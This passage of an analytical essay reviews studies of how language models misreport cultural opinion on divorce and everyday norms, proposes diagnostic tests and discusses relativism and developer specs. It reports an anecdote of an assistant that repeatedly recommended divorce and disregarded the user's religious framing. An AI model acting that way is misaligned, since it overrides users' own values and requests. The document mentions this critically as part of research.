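| Compression | Its differences between societies are too small | Standard deviation of the model's figures across societies / standard deviation of the survey's | 1 |
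| Wrong order | It misjudges which societies are more accepting | Correlation with the survey across societies | 1 |
| Outdated norm | It describes opinion at an earlier date | Years from the survey nearest the model's figure to the latest survey | 0 |

The correlation has to cover one question at a time, unlike Ramezani and Xu's, which mixed differences between topics with differences between countries.

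A model can make one of these errors without the others. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), Claude's averages on one survey measure were too low overall, but they still correlated at 0.65 with the real averages across the 27 European Union countries.

The next table gives invented ratings of divorce. Model P compresses the differences between countries and Model Q gets their order wrong.

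| Country | Survey, 2010 | Survey, 2020 | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 5.0 |

The standard deviation is 2.0 for the 2020 survey averages and 1.0 for Model P's figures, so Model P's ratio is 0.5. Its other measures are below, along with those of Model R, which repeats the 2010 survey exactly. All are comparisons with the 2020 survey.

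| Measure | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average signed difference | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.1 |
| Ratio of standard deviations | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Correlation across countries | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Average lag in years | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Model P's signed difference is zero only because its overestimates for the two least accepting countries cancel its underestimates for the two most accepting ones. Researchers should therefore also calculate the difference separately for groups of countries. Model Q has the right level and spread, but its figures are off by 2.4 points on average, three times Model P's error.

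The lag is the easiest measure to misread. Models P and Q both look four years out of date, although neither repeats the old survey. Opinion became more accepting in all five countries, and Model P's figures for the two most accepting countries are so low that they are closer to the 2010 results. A lag that appears only in the most accepting countries probably comes from compression. Model R lags in every country. Because its information is old, its level is also too low and its spread too small, so an outdated norm can look like the other errors.

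Comparing the ratio with the correlation helps explain compression. A forecaster who knows little about how countries differ should keep the estimates close together, and the average squared error is smallest when the ratio equals the correlation. Model P's ratio is far below its correlation, so its estimates track the differences between countries well but understate their size. Doubling each estimate's distance from the average would make the estimates perfect. Model Q's ratio is far above its correlation, so its estimates show large differences between countries but track the real ones poorly.

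The same calculation works for the real divorce ratings from 11 countries in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. The models' averages were 0.87 points too high, with a ratio of 0.31 and a correlation of 0.56. Without China, which the models rated as highly as Germany, the correlation would be 0.75. The ratio is well below the correlation, so the models' averages understated the differences between countries more than imperfect knowledge alone would explain. But combining different models and prompts tends to even out these differences, so a single model asked directly for a report might understate them less.

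### Everyday norms in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, by Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, compared the level, spread and order of models' reports with human answers from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. Participants rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The scenarios combine 15 behaviours with 10 situations and do not include divorce.

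The researchers asked each model, in English, to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give. They repeated each request five times and averaged the answers. After finding compression in GPT-5, they preregistered a prediction that three other models would show it, and all three did.

| Model | Average signed difference | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
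|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.32 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.64 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.19 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.44 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at predicting which acts people within a society find inappropriate, but poor at predicting how societies differ. A researcher who tested only one country, or combined all the scenarios into one correlation, could easily have missed this weakness. The models also overestimated how strict people were.

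Random error in the survey explains little of this. After Eriksson and colleagues corrected for it, the ratios were between 0.47 and 0.54 and the correlations between 0.26 and 0.40. The models also didn't compress their ratings in general, since within a society their ratings were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's.

GPT-5's ratio of 0.49 is higher than its correlation of 0.27. Stretching its estimates to match the real spread would therefore raise the average squared error in the differences by roughly half (the figure is rough because both numbers are averages over scenarios). For everyday norms, the models' main problem is that they wrongly rank which societies are more accepting. On divorce, the averages from *LLMs and Cultural Values* had the opposite pattern.

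Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a useful test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers calculated how much a model's estimated difference between the two countries grew for each point of difference in the survey, where perfect estimates would give 1. The results ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 with English prompts and from −0.19 to 0.06 with Arabic ones, so the models' estimates reflected essentially none of the difference.

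The models were less accurate for less developed societies, but most or all of that pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The models also recovered 26 to 44 percent of societies' departures from the world average in Asia, but only 18 to 29 percent in the West, which here includes all of Europe. This does not fit the idea that models represent Western norms in detail and others only vaguely.

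The models did lean Western when the researchers named no society and asked only how appropriate each act was. In three of the four models, these answers were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, followed by the United States. But Americans' actual survey answers ranked only between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness, depending on the model, so the models' default answers were more like their estimates of American views than like the views Americans reported. *Calibrated to Whom?* found something similar in JEV, whose answers without a persona were closer to those of its American personas than its Saudi ones, though distinct from both.

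The survey did not use representative samples. On average, 70 percent of a society's participants were students, and the average age was 28. However, when the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students and compared its estimates with students' answers, the correlation was only 0.30, versus 0.28 for the general prompt. Some of the apparent ranking errors may still be errors in the survey.

### National values and change over time

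Daryani and colleagues got much better results from four models by comparing them with the World Values Survey. They covered 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. Instead of scoring questions separately, they placed each country on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarises values in two dimensions:

- traditional to secular, which combines questions about God, national pride, authority, abortion and what children should learn;
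- survival to self-expression, which combines questions about happiness, trust, petitions, political goals and homosexuality.

The map uses the justifiability ratings for abortion and homosexuality but not for divorce. It positions Egypt, Peru and Turkey without any justifiability ratings because of gaps in the survey data.

The researchers converted the models' answers into positions on the same map and measured how far they were from the survey's positions. Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre, so placing every country at the centre would give an average error of 0.40.

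| | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Qwen3.6-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from latest survey, no country named | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Distance from latest survey, country named | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Spread ratio, traditional to secular | 1.09 | 0.65 | 1.02 | 0.89 |
| Spread ratio, survival to self-expression | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Average lag in years | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
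| Share of real change captured | 56% | 45% | 58% | 68% |

When the prompt named a country, all four models placed it fairly close to its latest position. Only three of the eight spread ratios were significantly below 1, and one of those only just. The largest errors were for Thailand, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Egypt. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of the East and Southeast Asian countries the models misplaced have plenty of online text in their languages, so a shortage of text may not explain the errors.

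The answers about abortion and homosexuality are the closest to divorce. Across all models, the average rating was 4.14 for abortion and 4.32 for homosexuality, compared with 3.23 and 3.58 in the survey. This matches the permissive lean on divorce in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, but the comparison is rough because the two sets of averages may weight countries differently.

When Daryani and colleagues named no country in the prompt, the models' answers did not clearly default to American views. Claude's answers were closest to its own description of Argentina, followed by Uruguay and Taiwan, with the United States outside the top five. Qwen's were closest to Taiwan. These results differ from those of Eriksson and colleagues, perhaps because the prompt asked for a description of people in general.

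To measure the lag, the researchers took each model's placement of a country when the prompt gave no year and found that country's nearest survey. They left out the four countries whose positions had barely changed. The average lags of 4.5 to 7 years suggest that the models' information is old, but this measure can't be negative. A model that misplaced countries at random around their latest positions would sometimes land nearer an older survey, so its average lag would also be above zero. Claude's placements were almost as close to the previous survey as to the latest one, at average distances of 0.184 and 0.180 units. The latest survey was the nearest for 36 percent of countries for Claude, while choosing one of each country's surveys at random would give 30 percent. Gemini and Qwen did better, at 56 and 58 percent.

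The evidence on change is stronger. The researchers asked each model about each country in each survey year, then compared how far the country moved in the model's answers with how far it moved in the survey. For the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, the typical model showed about half of the change. All four models also exaggerated movement in the four countries that had barely changed.

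The models did even worse on countries where opinion changed direction. In India, opinion moved one way between the early surveys and then turned back, and no model reproduced both the turn and at least half of the movement around it. Across six such countries and four models, only four of 24 attempts met that standard. This is a reason to doubt models' answers about divorce in India, where Pew found that disapproval had risen.

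Eriksson and colleagues also tested models on how norms had changed, using an earlier survey of 26 of the same societies. They asked the models to estimate people's ratings today and 20 years ago. The models got the direction of change right for 46 to 65 percent of scenarios. Guessing every time that norms had loosened would have been right for 56 percent. Much of the models' success came from scenarios about listening to music on headphones. Without those, only Gemini's estimates were clearly related to the real changes.

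### Moral stereotyping

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire on six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people by merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The models overestimated some values, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. They also overestimated overall moral concern in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in others, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

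*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the human answers came from 90,802 people. The researchers asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each question ten times, and ran similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro. They also surveyed 4,666 people across nine countries, using languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, then prompted the models in the same languages. The models still understated moral concern outside the West. A separate questionnaire about cooperation, covering 63 countries, showed the same pattern.

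This is an error of level whose direction differs by region, so a worldwide average could hide it. If Nigerians actually express more moral concern than Canadians, raising the Canadian figure and lowering the Nigerian one either shrinks the difference, which is compression, or reverses it, which is an error of order. If Nigerians express less, the same errors exaggerate the difference.

The study's overall measure of error doesn't separate these cases. It is the distance between the model's six scores and the survey's:

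distance = √(sum of the six squared differences)

A model that rates all six values half a point too high gets a distance of 1.22, and so does a model that rates three of them half a point too high and the other three half a point too low. Lowering every figure would correct the first model, but the second is wrong about which values people care about most. Dolan reports that distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa.

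The questionnaire doesn't ask about divorce, but the results fit the models' answers about India and Iran, which portray attitudes to divorce there as permissive. A model that underestimates how much people care about purity and morality in general may also underestimate how many condemn divorce. But the models are old, and the main survey recruited people online, which may have favoured educated participants with international connections. Atari, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the errors probably come from both the training data and the later training of chatbots, but the study did not separate their effects.

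### Why compression is strong in one study and slight in another

The ratios were below 0.5 for everyday norms, but most were close to 1 on the cultural map. Part of the difference may arise because the map combines several questions. If a model answers as though religious countries were traditional in every way, its errors on separate questions will go in the same direction, and adding the answers together will exaggerate the differences between countries. This can offset the compression on each question.

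Suppose an index averages five questions, each with a standard deviation of 1 across countries in the survey. The standard deviation of the index is

√((1 + 4 × c) / 5)

where c is the average correlation between the questions. If c is 0.3 in the survey, the result is 0.66. Now suppose a model compresses every question to 0.7 of its real spread but has a c of 0.9. Its index has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(4.6 / 5) = 0.67. The ratio for the index is about 1, although the model understates the differences on every question by 30 percent. Daryani and colleagues report spread ratios only for the two dimensions, so their results don't show whether the models compress the answers about abortion or homosexuality.

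The models may also have learned the World Values Survey's results, which have been public for decades, whereas the everyday norms study appeared in 2025. A model that has learned the published country averages, or descriptions of the map, could place countries accurately without having learned much about norms the survey doesn't cover. Researchers could check for this with surveys published after the model's training ended.

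The response format is a less likely explanation. Every model still compressed the differences when Eriksson and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100, and when they separately asked the models directly how appropriate each act was in a society. Unlike Daryani and colleagues, they did not ask the models for full distributions of answers, so the format could still play some part.

Eriksson and colleagues suggest another reason why models predict some norms more accurately than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models were more accurate on behaviour that survey participants tended to call vulgar. People may write openly about how countries differ over kissing in public but rarely explain where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. On this view, models should predict norms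 about divorce well, because newspapers, churches and parliaments discuss it constantly.

The idea is a plausible explanation for how well models order countries, but Eriksson and colleagues studied only 15 behaviours and did not measure how much text discusses each one. It also does not explain compression well. The divorce ratings in *LLMs and Cultural Values* had a better correlation than those for most everyday norms, but only about a third of the real spread. Mohammadi and colleagues also reported compression on much-discussed moral topics, though from a less reliable comparison. A model may therefore learn from public discussion that Indians are less accepting of divorce than Germans, but not by how much. Researchers could test this by asking the same models about divorce and everyday behaviour in the same countries and format, then comparing the results with how often the training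 text discusses each topic across cultures.

### A sequence of tests

A model can report local opinion poorly because it lacks the information or because the question fails to bring out what the model has learned. Eriksson and colleagues say their results don't distinguish these two causes. A model can also report local opinion accurately and still give a verdict that differs from it. The following tests, in order, help to separate these cases.

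1. Compare the report with a simple guess. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), adding a country's name to the description of a simulated respondent improved the match with the European Social Survey, but a regional average from the survey predicted the national averages better. A model whose figures for African countries are no more accurate than the regional average of 3.8 hasn't shown that it knows how those countries differ on divorce.

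2. Ask for the same report in other ways. The researcher could use the local language, request a full distribution, or ask which of two countries is more accepting. Mohammadi and colleagues got far better reports from GPT-4o when they had it recall a country's norms before giving a score. If a new wording improves the order of countries, the model had knowledge that the old one didn't elicit. A wider spread alone isn't enough. Researchers should choose the wording on half of the countries and test it on the rest, because the best of many wordings will look good partly by luck.

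3. Rescale the figures. The researcher fits a straight line between the model's figures and the survey's for half of the countries, then uses it to correct the others. If most of the error disappears, the model knew how the countries compared but misjudged the level or the size of the differences. Model P would pass this test and Model Q would fail.

4. Supply information. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) gave models descriptions of people's values drawn from their survey answers, which made predictions more accurate, particularly for countries that models represent poorly. If a model's report is accurate only with such help, it probably lacked the knowledge. This can't be certain, since an untried wording might have worked. The information also mustn't give away the answer. In *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support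 for climate action*, accuracy across 125 countries depended almost entirely on a single figure in the prompt, so good results said little about what the models knew of each country.

5. Ask for the verdict separately. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) used three questions about reporting someone's wrongdoing: "Is it right to report?", "Do people report?" and "Do you report?" For divorce, the researcher would ask whether it is acceptable, and then what people in the user's country think. If the second answer is accurate and the first differs from it, ignorance of local opinion can't explain the verdict.

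The questions and answer options should stay the same throughout. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines a test in which models are given either a specific social rule or only a country's name, and must label an action acceptable, unacceptable or neither. "Neither" is correct when the rule doesn't apply to the action, but a model given only the country's name can't tell which rule is meant. Its score can therefore fall even if it has learned the country's norms well.

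The table applies the tests to invented answers about India, where the survey average is 3.1.

| Request | Model S | Model T | Model U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, plain question | 5.9 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Report, after recalling Indian norms | 5.8 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Report, after receiving Indians' answers to related questions | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Verdict, asked in Hindi | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Model S seems to lack knowledge of Indian opinion, and Model T has it but reports it accurately only when the question is better. Model U reports Indian opinion accurately but gives a verdict that differs from it. All three models give the same verdict, so a researcher who asked only for verdicts could not have told them apart. The pattern also has to hold in other countries, because a model that lowered its figure after any long prompt would look like Model T on India but would give inaccurate figures for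 the Netherlands.

A gap between Model U's verdict and its report of local opinion doesn't alone show that training overrode the model's information about India, because its verdicts may never have depended on local opinion. The researcher could put the survey average in the prompt and ask for the verdict again. If it stays at 7, information about local opinion doesn't change it. The researcher could also compare copies of the model from before and after post-training to see whether the verdict used to be closer to the report. If the verdict moved away during post-training while the report stayed accurate, the override happened then.

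## When disagreement with local opinion is a fault

A model that misreports what Indians think of divorce has made a factual mistake, whether or not divorce is acceptable. If it reports their opinion correctly and then tells an Indian user that divorce is acceptable, any mistake is moral rather than factual, and surveys alone can't establish whether it has made one.

Some faults don't depend on any view about divorce. If a user asks for advice within Catholic teaching and the model gives advice that disregards it, the model has failed to do what the user asked. If the model tells English speakers that the decision is theirs but tells Hindi speakers that divorce is wrong, and nobody at the company that developed it chose that difference, it is treating users unequally for no reason.

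### The argument for matching local opinion

According to Piper, some papers treat models' Western liberal answers as a bias that developers should correct. The reasoning behind that view could run as follows:

1. What is right for a person to do depends on the moral standards of that person's society.
2. A society's standards are the views that most of its members hold.
3. Surveys show what those views are.
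4. A model can tell which society a user belongs to.
5. A model's verdict should therefore match the majority view in surveys of the user's society.

The claim that right and wrong depend on a society's standards is a form of moral relativism. It implies that anyone who disagrees with the majority is mistaken, however good their reasons. Most Kenyans called divorce unacceptable in 2013, but fewer than a third did in 2025. On this view, divorce stopped being wrong there because opinion changed, and Kenyans who accepted it early were mistaken until enough others agreed with them. A relativist can accept that, but many of the people whose opinions the relativist wants to respect could not. An Indian who tells a pollster that divorce is wrong presumably thinks it would still be wrong if other Indians changed their minds.

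Other arguments for matching local opinion don't rely on relativism. One is that a woman who divorces may lose her family's support, so advice that ignores local opinion could hurt her. But how her family will react is a question of fact, and the model can warn her about it without telling her that divorce is wrong.

Another objection is that a few foreign companies arguably should not use their power to change what people across the world think about marriage. This is a serious worry, but a model that repeats the majority's view also influences the debate, by reinforcing what most people already believe.

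If most people in a society reject a model's verdict, they may know something that the model's answer leaves out, such as how divorced women there support themselves. Their disagreement is a good reason to look for what is missing and to state the verdict less firmly, but not to adopt the majority's view if nothing turns up.

Even someone who accepts that society sets the standard has to find a majority opinion, and in Kenya in 2025 none of the three answers to Pew's question had majority support. A developer could make the model's answers match a smaller group, such as people of the user's religion or generation, but those groups are divided too. Matching each user's existing opinion would be flattery.

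The survey questions are also too general to settle a particular case. Someone who rates divorce at 2 may still think that a beaten wife should leave, and someone who rates it at 9 may think that a couple with a newborn should wait. A model could reproduce Indians' survey answers on divorce perfectly and still be wrong about what most Indians would say about the marriage a user has described. And the language of a question often doesn't show where the user lives.

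Talat and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They criticized Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI had trained on moral judgments from online workers. Delphi answered descriptions of acts with phrases such as "it's wrong", and its makers presented it as describing people's judgments. Talat and colleagues argued that a program that tells a user an act is wrong is making a moral judgment, whatever its makers intended. Replacing the workers with a representative sample of Indians would change whose opinions the program repeated, but it would still present combined opinions as a moral judgment. The objection does not apply to a model that only reports what Indians think.

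### Representation and human rights

If majorities can be wrong, a model that matches more societies may also repeat more of their mistakes. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tried to measure this. They had five models, all now old, answer the World Values Survey's multiple-choice questions without naming a country. They then calculated

violation rate = answers that conflict with at least one article of a human rights document / all answers

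The study used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional documents. The first row of the table is a rank correlation that measures how much more a model's answers resembled those of Western countries than those of other countries, where 0 means no Western lean.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western lean | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
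| Violations, Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 15.6% | 14.0% |
| Violations, Southeast Asian declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Violations, Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 12.3% | 15.4% |
| Violations, African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models with less Western answers, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights. That is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5's answers leaned the most Western, yet its violation rate was almost the same as Qwen's under the Universal Declaration and higher than BLOOM's under all three regional documents. The table is better evidence of GPT-4's advantage over the other models than of a tendency for models that represent other cultures to commit more violations.

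The scoring is also uncertain. Three language models decided by majority vote whether each answer was a violation, and all three (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) were among the models being tested. Their decisions matched the human classification in 91 percent of the 150 answers checked. But if about 14 percent of answers are violations, a judge that never found one would be right about 86 percent of the time. Some of the answers counted as violations were factual claims rather than moral views. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running in elections, and the judges counted this as a breach of political rights, although it might be accurate for some country.

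Majority opinion can still conflict with rights, and the survey answers show this more clearly than the models' scores do. Zhou and colleagues report that 91 percent of New Zealanders said it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched opinion in Tajikistan would tell users there that wife-beating is sometimes justified, and few people who want models to represent more cultures would want that.

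Divorce is harder to judge by a rights standard, and the study doesn't report results for it separately. Article 16 of the Universal Declaration gives men and women equal rights in marriage and when a marriage ends. A law that let only husbands divorce would violate it, but the article doesn't address whether divorce is morally acceptable.

Piper's defence of liberal answers has a similar limit. Piper rejects cultural relativism and thinks a model is right to answer that a daughter deserves higher education as much as a son, even if most speakers of the language disagree. The same reasoning supports an equal right to divorce for wives and husbands. It gives less guidance on whether a particular couple should stay together, because either choice can be compatible with equality.

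Piper argues that no AI can be unbiased, and does not regard liberal opinion as neutral either. Piper wants models to help users build the strongest case both for and against their own views, and welcomes similar answers across languages because they keep people in "a single shared reality". This is a clear benefit for factual questions, but for contested moral questions it also means that any mistake in the shared answer reaches everyone.

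### An assistant that kept recommending divorce

Mikros, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, describes a widely shared video in which a Kuwaiti expert on education and social issues asked an AI assistant about marital problems involving faith, family history and duties to the community. The assistant repeatedly recommended divorce, and its advice hardly changed when the prompts included perspectives from Islamic teaching.

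This is a second-hand anecdote. Mikros doesn't name the assistant, quote the prompts or say how many times the expert tried, so we can't tell from the anecdote how often models do this. It is consistent with the finding that models rate divorce as more acceptable than people in Egypt or Iran do, but recommending divorce goes much further than calling it acceptable.

It is also unclear what kind of fault the assistant committed. If the expert asked for advice within Islamic teaching and got generic advice, the assistant ignored a reasonable request, which is a fault whatever one thinks of divorce. If the expert only mentioned the teaching as a consideration, the assistant may have weighed it and disagreed. Calling that a fault requires an argument about how much weight the teaching deserved. Islamic law permits divorce, so even advice within the tradition could have led to divorce.

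Mikros offers two explanations but doesn't test either. The first is that religious and communal voices may appear only as fragments in training text that other outlooks dominate. The second is that developers who worry about liability may train models to prefer "protective exits", since advice to leave seems less risky than advice to stay. This would produce a lean towards divorce even if nobody involved approved of divorce.

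The stronger part of the case is about accountability. An imam, therapist or elder who gives bad advice has to answer for it to a community, and sometimes to a regulator. A chatbot gives the same advice with no such consequences. Mikros therefore wants models to:

- ask questions before recommending anything, and state their uncertainty;
- draw on sources that a community trusts, such as fatwas and pastoral guidance, and show users where the advice came from;
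- refer people to human advisers on high-stakes matters such as marriage, abuse and custody;
- let users ask for advice "within X tradition unless safety is at risk".

None of this is the same as matching national opinion. Mikros accepts that divorce is sometimes the right answer and doesn't want to shield tradition from criticism. A user may also choose a tradition that only a minority in their country follows, such as Catholicism in Kuwait or Islam in Germany.

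### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models as the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the model was generally supposed to describe laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives, without taking a stance, when asked whether euthanasia should be legal. But when asked about fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, it was supposed to say clearly that they are wrong. OpenAI accepted that the model might therefore stay neutral on matters that some people find immoral.

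If divorce counts as a contested moral question, the fault under these rules is giving a verdict, not disagreeing with local opinion. A model that tells an Indian user that divorce is acceptable breaks the rules, and it would break them equally by agreeing with most Indians.

It isn't obvious that divorce counts as contested, though. In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether it is okay to enjoy reading erotica with their wife, and the approved reply is that it is "perfectly okay" if both are comfortable with it. Many religious people would disagree, but the reply applies a standard based on consent and treats the question as settled. Divorce could be classed as either contested or settled, depending on who decides.

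In another example, closer to Mikros's story, a user who has lost interest in a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. In the approved reply, the assistant asks what changed and leaves the decision to the user, while in the disapproved reply it tells the user that the relationship is over and it is time to move on. An assistant that repeatedly recommended divorce would be giving the disapproved kind of reply.

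OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to judge well in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should still approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not infer such a request from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Under that rule, a model should not condemn divorce just because the question is in Hindi.

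The new version also includes an instruction for models to follow relevant social norms. Newsroom America describes this as part of acting with care, alongside following professional norms, so it seems to concern how models behave rather than whether their moral opinions should match local ones.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with difficult cases. But one passage that Mowshowitz quotes is relevant to divorce. It warns that a model undermines a person's agency if it privately decides what that person "really" wants. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about where that reflection will lead as the user's decision. A model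 following this advice could ask a religious user how divorce fits with her faith, but could not assume that her faith had already answered the question or that she would be happier without her faith.

OpenAI is reluctant to rule on moral questions partly because of how it sees its own role. In *our approach to the model spec*, OpenAI explains that it doesn't train models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own idea of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding which questions are contested and which have clear answers still requires some moral judgment, as the erotica example shows.

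Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* plays a similar role for the Claude models, and Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude. In the text published in January 2026, the company asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer its own opinions on divisive ones. Both Anthropic and OpenAI warn that their models don't always behave as intended. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new rules.

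Much of the research on bias bypasses these defaults by making a model choose an answer. A model that rates divorce 7 in such a test might not offer an opinion on divorce when someone asks for help with a marriage, but its leaning may still affect which arguments it emphasises in a longer answer.

### Two marriages and five policies

Suppose a woman from a religious family tells a chatbot that she is unhappy with her husband, who treats her decently, and asks whether it would be wrong to divorce him. Another woman writes that her husband hits her and that her relatives say a good wife stays. The table shows how a chatbot would probably answer each woman under five policies.

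| Policy | Unhappy but safe marriage | Violent marriage |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for all | Tells her divorce is acceptable, wherever she lives | Tells her the violence is wrong and she may leave |
| Local matching | Condemns divorce in India and accepts it in Germany | May tell her to stay where most people condemn divorce |
| Laying out several views | Gives religious and secular reasons for staying and for leaving | May present the violence as open to debate |
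| Asking about her values | Helps her work out what her faith and her marriage require of her | May mistake fear or family pressure for her values |
| Declining | Sends her to a counsellor or cleric | May leave her without urgent help |

For a woman in an unhappy but safe marriage, giving the same verdict to everyone is consistent, but it takes a side on a question that divides thoughtful people and leaves out commitments that matter to her. Matching local opinion leaves them out too, since she may be more or less devout than her neighbours. Asking about her values is the best approach. This doesn't require agreeing with whatever she says first. If she wrongly believes that her religion forbids divorce, the model should correct her.

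Laying out several views works well alongside those questions if the model describes the views accurately. If she lives in India and the model overestimates how acceptable Indians find divorce, it will make her relatives sound more tolerant than they probably are. Such errors can harm users even when the model gives no verdict.

The developer also has to decide how much space each view gets. A passage in OpenAI's 2025 rules made that space proportional to the view's acceptance and the evidence for it, but didn't specify whose acceptance counts. If Indian opinion in 2025 set the proportions, the case against divorce would get about five times as much space as the case for it, because 65 percent of Indians called divorce unacceptable and 12 percent called it acceptable. If German opinion set them, the case for divorce would get nearly 12 times as much space as the case against it.

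Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a test called "maximum equal approval" for answers about political controversies. People on each side judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective. The same percentage of each side should approve, and that percentage should be as high as possible, regardless of how many people are on each side. A developer could also apply the test to divorce. With invented figures, an answer approved by 65 percent of those who accept divorce and 65 percent of those who condemn it would beat one approved by 85 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second.

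Applied strictly, the test would also rank that answer above one that satisfies 90 percent of one side and 80 percent of the other, even though both sides like the second answer better. Allowing a small difference between the sides would fix this. A deeper problem is that the test measures only whether people feel fairly represented, so an answer could pass and still misstate how often divorced couples regret their decision.

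A model can suggest a counsellor and still discuss a moral question. Mikros favours referring people to human advisers when the stakes are high, but OpenAI took a different view in its 2025 rules, on the grounds that refusing to discuss a polarising subject favours the status quo. A referral alone may also send the woman in the unhappy marriage back to the relatives or clergy whose opinions she already knows.

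Local matching does worst in the case of the violent marriage, since a local majority may condemn divorce or excuse the beating. The other positions largely agree on this case. Mikros makes an exception for safety, Piper praises the chatbots for telling a woman whose husband had hit her that it was not her fault, and a developer can treat domestic violence as a violation of rights that need not be weighed against anything else. The model should say plainly that the violence is wrong and help the woman find safety.

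Even then, whether she should divorce is a separate question. Leaving a violent partner can be dangerous, and she may need a safe place to stay before she needs a lawyer. The model can tell her she is entitled to leave without insisting that she file for divorce.

The two cases can also be hard to tell apart. A woman may describe a controlling husband as merely difficult. Chatbots have often written the letters that controlling partners asked for, particularly in Hindi and Chinese. A policy that defers to tradition "unless safety is at risk" works only if the model detects the risk, so the model should ask the woman whether she feels safe at home before discussing what her faith or neighbours think of divorce.
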